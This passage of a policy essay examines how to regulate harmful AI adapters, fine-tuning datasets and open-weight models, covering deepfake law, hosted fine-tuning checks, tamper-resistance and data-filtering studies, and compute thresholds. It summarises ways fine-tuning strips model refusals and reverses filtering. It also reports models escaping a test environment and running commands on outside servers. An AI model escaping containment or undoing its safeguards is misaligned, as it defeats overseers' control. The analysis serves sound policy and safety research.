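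The drawback is that somebody has to prove the purpose. Makers have often supplied the evidence themselves, in the name, tags and description they wrote to attract users. In one Civitai description, the maker explained that the model's training pictures were pornographic and that its output would tend to be too. As makers learn that such descriptions can be used in court, they will probably write less. Police would then need the training pictures, private messages or a test of the adapter.

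### Three hard cases

Suppose one person posts an adapter for a sexual pose, trained on professional adult actors, and another posts an adapter for an actress's face, advertised with ordinary portraits. Users can load both and make sexual pictures of the actress. 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* found this kind of combination on Civitai. Each adapter can help create a fake intimate image, but each also has other uses, so a court would have to infer each maker's purpose from the circumstances. The case against the maker of the face adapter would be stronger if its page had a tag such as "nsfw", or if the same account also offered the pose adapter.

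The defence of having taken all reasonable steps suits a company that runs a model on its own servers and can block requests. Someone who posts a downloadable file cannot supervise its use. They could add a warning or refuse to publish faces of real people, but it isn't clear which steps a court would accept.

A safety researcher who holds a dataset of captions that someone else wrote to train a model for child abuse images could be committing an offence. The dataset contains no images, but it is electronic information made to help create them. The researcher could argue that they held it to prevent crime, but would have to prove it. The Act also lets the government authorise organisations to hold such tools for testing, and *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* presents this as a way for companies to check that their safeguards work. A student without an authorised employer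 would be taking a real risk. If the dataset concerned adult deepfakes, holding it would be lawful, and sending it to a colleague for research probably would be too. Neither offence covers a text dataset that only weakens a chatbot's refusals.

The last case is a person who merges a harmful adapter into its base model. Merging gets around a rule that applies only to adapters, but it offers little protection against a law on making or adapting any "thing". If the person knows what the adapter is for, they have arguably made a second illegal tool. Someone who later downloads the merged model for its painting style could rely on not having known about the harmful adapter. Someone who runs an account that automatically converts thousands of other people's models would find that defence harder to use if the file names were explicit, and could not claim a host's exemption for files they had uploaded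 themselves. A blend of ten adapters in which only one is harmful would be harder still to judge, because the court would have to decide what the whole blend was made for.

### Laws elsewhere

Most other countries punish people for the images rather than for the tools used to make them. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for Northern Ireland's legislature, describes South Korea's law as among the most comprehensive. The South Korean law allows up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one. Australian federal law punishes sending such material, with a longer maximum sentence if the sender also created it.

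The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither rule covers adapters, because an adapter is not an image. California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, comes closer by allowing lawsuits over online services whose main purpose is to make such images. It can also reach companies that knowingly keep those services running, which could include payment processors. However, posting a single adapter file may not count as running a service.

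A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise producing and sharing some sexual deepfakes by June 2027. When the EU revised its AI Act in 2026, the Council and the European Parliament both backed a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent, though an adapter alone may not count as a system.

### Deterrence and displacement

The UK offences are too new to have produced much evidence. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. That rise came before the child abuse tool offence was in force, so it is not evidence against the law. The figure also covers only the images the charity found.

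Experience with the older image offences is discouraging. Refuge's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* says that many of the women the charity supports received an inadequate response from the police. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) lists anonymity, missing platform data and national borders among the obstacles to prosecution. People who make adapters would be at least as hard to trace as people who use them to make images.

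Finding private copies would be even harder. Border officers can scan a phone for known child abuse images in about 15 seconds, and the new Act will let them require travellers they reasonably suspect to unlock their phones. The scan compares files with a police database, so it would miss a newly trained adapter even if the database included older ones.

Casual users are a more promising target. In the NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a survey commissioned by the police, one in four people saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it. Some of them might stop if they learned that it is a crime, and others might not bother once the adapters are off the large sites. Training an adapter takes only 15 minutes, but it requires a good graphics card and some idea of how to do it.

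Some users will turn to tools that need no adapter. The police investigations that IBTimes UK covers involved pictures made with Grok, a chatbot that anyone can use without training anything. Removing adapters helps less if a mainstream service produces the same picture on request, though the company behind such a service is much easier to find and fine than 2,804 anonymous accounts.

Committed users have already archived files and moved them to another host. Prosecutors could achieve most against these users by pursuing the few prolific makers and the people who organise the archives. Some uploaders had published only one model, but one account had published 975, and convicting its owner would stop them from making more.

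## Controlling what the artifact needs in order to work

An adapter works only with its base model, and most instruction datasets have no effect until someone trains a model on them. Training requires processors, and some kinds of harm also require a physical material or a computer with an unpatched vulnerability. Processors, DNA orders and unpublished base models are much easier to track than a file of a few megabytes, so controlling them might work better than controlling the file.

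### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

A company can sell fine-tuning of a closed-weight model without giving the customer any trained weights. In the usual arrangement, which *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes, the customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains an adapter, typically a LoRA, on it. The adapter stays on the provider's servers, and the customer sends requests to the tuned model there. The provider is therefore responsible for safety, as *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out, and could be sued over harmful answers.

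Microsoft checks for harmful content before and after training. If its software finds harmful content above a set severity in the dataset, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. The customer gets a list of the harmful categories it found, such as violence or self-harm. If training succeeds, Microsoft tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, states that the company checks all fine-tuned models. OpenAI also uses classifiers to sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning and loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. But OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three versions of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as suitable for supervised fine-tuning. The classifiers may therefore not cover fine-tuned models.

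These checks can miss harmful jobs. The ten examples that weakened a model's refusals in 2023, described earlier, went through OpenAI's hosted service. According to a Stanford HAI brief on the work, compromising GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Screening the data more carefully only partly solves the problem, because common toxicity filters miss some harmless-looking examples that weaken safety, according to *DataShield* (2026).

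Testing the tuned model can catch some of what the filters miss, but someone has to decide how much change to allow. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that reads the dataset, questions the model before and after tuning, and scores the risk. In one example, the agent examined 1,000 ordinary records from the Alpaca dataset. The model tuned on them gave harmful answers 7.33% of the time, compared with 5.33% for the base model. The agent rated the risk as minimal, but a provider that rejected any increase in harmful answers would have turned the customer away.

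Customers already run into false alarms. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset for planning data analysis had passed OpenAI's tests but later failed them with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had updated its system to prevent this.

A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that date, only if OpenAI agrees.

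However, this control covers only the provider's own models. A customer whose dataset fails the checks can still train an open-weight model on it.

### The last decision an open-weight developer makes

Developers have proposed ways to protect a model before its release, during later fine-tuning and after fine-tuning has damaged it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that protection during or after fine-tuning requires control over the tuning process. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release, because anyone can then modify the model on their own computer. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights before release.

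Hossain and colleagues tested how well such protection lasts. They took 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering, and tried nine kinds of modification on each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing they were. They counted only modifications that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, to exclude models that had merely become incoherent.

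Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 after at least one modification. The most effective hardening method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model's accuracy on the knowledge test was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, so few people would choose to use it. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to modify as their smaller counterparts.

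Hardening did better against weak attempts. When the researchers limited training to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, one carefully adjusted defence cut the resulting score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Hardening may therefore protect a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a few harmful records, even if it does little to stop someone who wants a harmful model.

### Leaving knowledge out of the base model

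A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, instead of training it not to share that knowledge. An adapter that weakens the model's refusals would then give access to much less of it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They listed terms common in papers on potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the suspect documents to a classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

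The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the excluded biology but similarly on everything else. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Protections that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included it. A second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information. Filtering also does not reliably stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, because neither behaviour depends on a few specialised facts. The models were also small, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge.

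O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, and say that the collection of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material from which they drew their own data cost more than $200,000 to create. If they are right, filtering a base model's training data makes a small, expert dataset more valuable, and gives governments more reason to control such datasets before anyone releases them.

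Three studies from late 2026 report less hopeful results for filtering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published. They made a mathematical change to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same, then trained it for 293 steps on biology questions. It got 69.3% of those questions right, compared with 58.5% without the change and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. On new questions it scored 54%, up from 45.3% but below the unfiltered model's 60%.

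Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their test was far shorter than the original one, and with only three runs of each model, the remaining gap could be due to chance. But the result undermines the idea that a model will be slow to learn a subject simply because it initially lacks knowledge of it. To certify a model as resistant, a regulator would need much stronger evidence than a single set of fine-tuning tests.

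Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did more than filter the training data. While training models from scratch, they regularly adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for a dangerous subject. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from threefold to twentyfold, and the damage to general knowledge was small.

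In absolute terms, though, 2.09 million tokens is very little. By the usual estimate, the training takes:

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

That is about a tenth of the small fine-tuning run estimated earlier. Filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, probably because predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than answering specialised questions. If the advantage kept growing with model size, the method could matter for much larger models, but nobody has tried it on one.

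Some developers of biological models leave viral data out of training, and researchers have also measured the cost of reversing this filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with and without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The researchers estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

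But training the protein models on some families of viruses did little to improve their performance on others, so withholding new data on a dangerous family could limit what models learn about it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough and that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They also mention a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a removable part of a model, so that a developer could publish a version without that part and offer the full version to trusted users.

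### Renting a processor for six minutes

Training an open-weight model on a dataset requires a processor, which many people rent. Governments have considered using cloud companies to detect dangerous training. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models. A presidential order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, had set reporting thresholds based on the amount of computation. The table compares those thresholds with some small training runs, assuming one processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

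| Run or threshold | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning medicine in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 32 seconds |
| Small supervised fine-tuning run | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 minutes |
| Longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours |
| 2023 threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | 8 years |
| 2023 threshold for other models | 10²⁶ | 8,000 years |

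A threshold low enough to catch the six-minute run would also catch a student's homework. The rental company can see who paid and when and how heavily the processor was used, but those records look the same for harmful and harmless runs. To tell them apart, the company would have to read the customer's files. Hospitals, law firms and banks rent processors on the understanding that it won't, and staff who did look would face the difficulties described earlier in judging datasets and adapters. A customer who wanted to avoid such checks could use a good graphics card at home instead.

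Identity checks could still help investigators afterwards. If police find a harmful adapter and learn when and where it was trained, rental records might identify its maker. But the checks would have to withstand false identities. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, cites a disclosure by Anthropic that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of about 670 per account. A company can look for collection on that scale, but someone who wanted a dataset of 1,000 answers would need only one or two such accounts.

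Some companies do handle the artifact itself, for example by fine-tuning open-weight models on customers' datasets or by storing customers' adapters and running them on request. Such a company could screen data and test adapters much as Microsoft does, and cut off customers who misuse them. Stout argues more generally that firms providing access to models can often prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. But if the company lets a customer download the finished adapter, it can't control how the adapter is used afterward.

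### Protection further on

Some protections work even if everyone has the file. Suppose an adapter helps a model explain how to rebuild a dangerous virus. An attacker still needs the virus's genetic material, and most people would have to order it from a company that makes DNA. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. An industry group has had common rules for this since 2009. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned the method from an adapter, a chatbot or a textbook.

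DNA screening has gaps. Some companies don't do it, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some screening programs missed toxins that AI tools had redesigned. After the programs' makers issued an update, the programs detected, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A few companies could install that update and protect everyone a dangerous order might have harmed.

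Software patching has a similar advantage. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, and in May the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers. Patched computers were safe from that attack no matter how many copies of the worm existed. A patch would likewise protect against an adapter trained to exploit one known flaw. But many organisations, including British hospitals, had not installed the Windows patch after two months, and a patch can only address a flaw that somebody has found. Stout describes an internal test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models combined several previously unknown flaws, escaped their test environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

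Other harms have no later stage at which to intervene. A sexual deepfake harms its victim as soon as someone shares it, so a check on materials or a software repair can't help.

### The argument over restricting base models

The main case for restricting open-weight releases is that they can't be undone. One decision about a capable base model affects every adapter anyone might later make for it, including those regulators could never find individually. Hossain and colleagues' results strengthen this argument, since none of the 21 models kept its safeguards. The argument also becomes more pressing as open-weight models improve. Stout reports that even sceptics rated Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as roughly equal to the best public models from early that year.

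In 2024, NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of the US report described earlier, compared restriction with monitoring and with leaving developers alone. Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and target specific risks, but it would be expensive and could burden small companies. Promoting openness would help academics and small businesses but leave the government knowing less about the dangers. NTIA also warned that restrictions in one country would leave the risks in place if other capable countries did not follow.

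That warning fits the present situation fairly well. The January 2025 US control on model weights exempted published weights, and the administration's July 2025 AI plan encouraged American companies to release open models. The following month, China's State Council called for support for open-source AI communities. Chinese companies have since released many of the most widely used open-weight models, and a US ban on publication would not bind them.

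US officials have threatened Chinese developers over how they make their models rather than over releasing them openly. According to Stout, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade restrictions were possible. Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would restrict what American firms could supply it, but would not stop an American from downloading K3. Stout adds that the main US sanctions law exempts informational materials, which might cover a free model file.

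Restrictions would also hinder safety research. Rosati and colleagues could find the weakness in *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models, and Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of all 21 models for their tests. A government could let approved researchers examine unpublished models, but it would have to know in advance who was likely to find a weakness.

Stout objects on economic grounds that a ban would protect a few large American companies from cheap competition. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that free models discourage investment in the most advanced ones. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for better models if the difference is worth the price, and that free software such as Linux did not stop companies from investing in computing. This reply is persuasive about prices, but it doesn't answer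 the safety argument, because a cheap model that helps an attacker is a problem even in a healthy market.

Restricting access to model weights would also hurt defenders. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers to look for phishing emails or examine security logs without sending private data elsewhere. Han and Takahashi needed the base models' weights to build the safety-restoring adapter described earlier. In their tests on Qwen models, the safety gains tended to come with more refusals of harmless requests or some loss of general ability.

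These drawbacks make a general ban hard to justify for models no more dangerous than those already public, since attackers would use the older ones. Restriction makes more sense for a model with a dangerous ability that no published model has. Even then, it might work only until another developer, perhaps in another country, publishes a similar model. One commenter whom NTIA quotes proposed that developers first offer such a model through their own servers, and publish the weights only after a long enough period without serious problems. A delay of several months would be most useful against hacking, because software makers could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had it. It would help less with biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be repaired like a software flaw.
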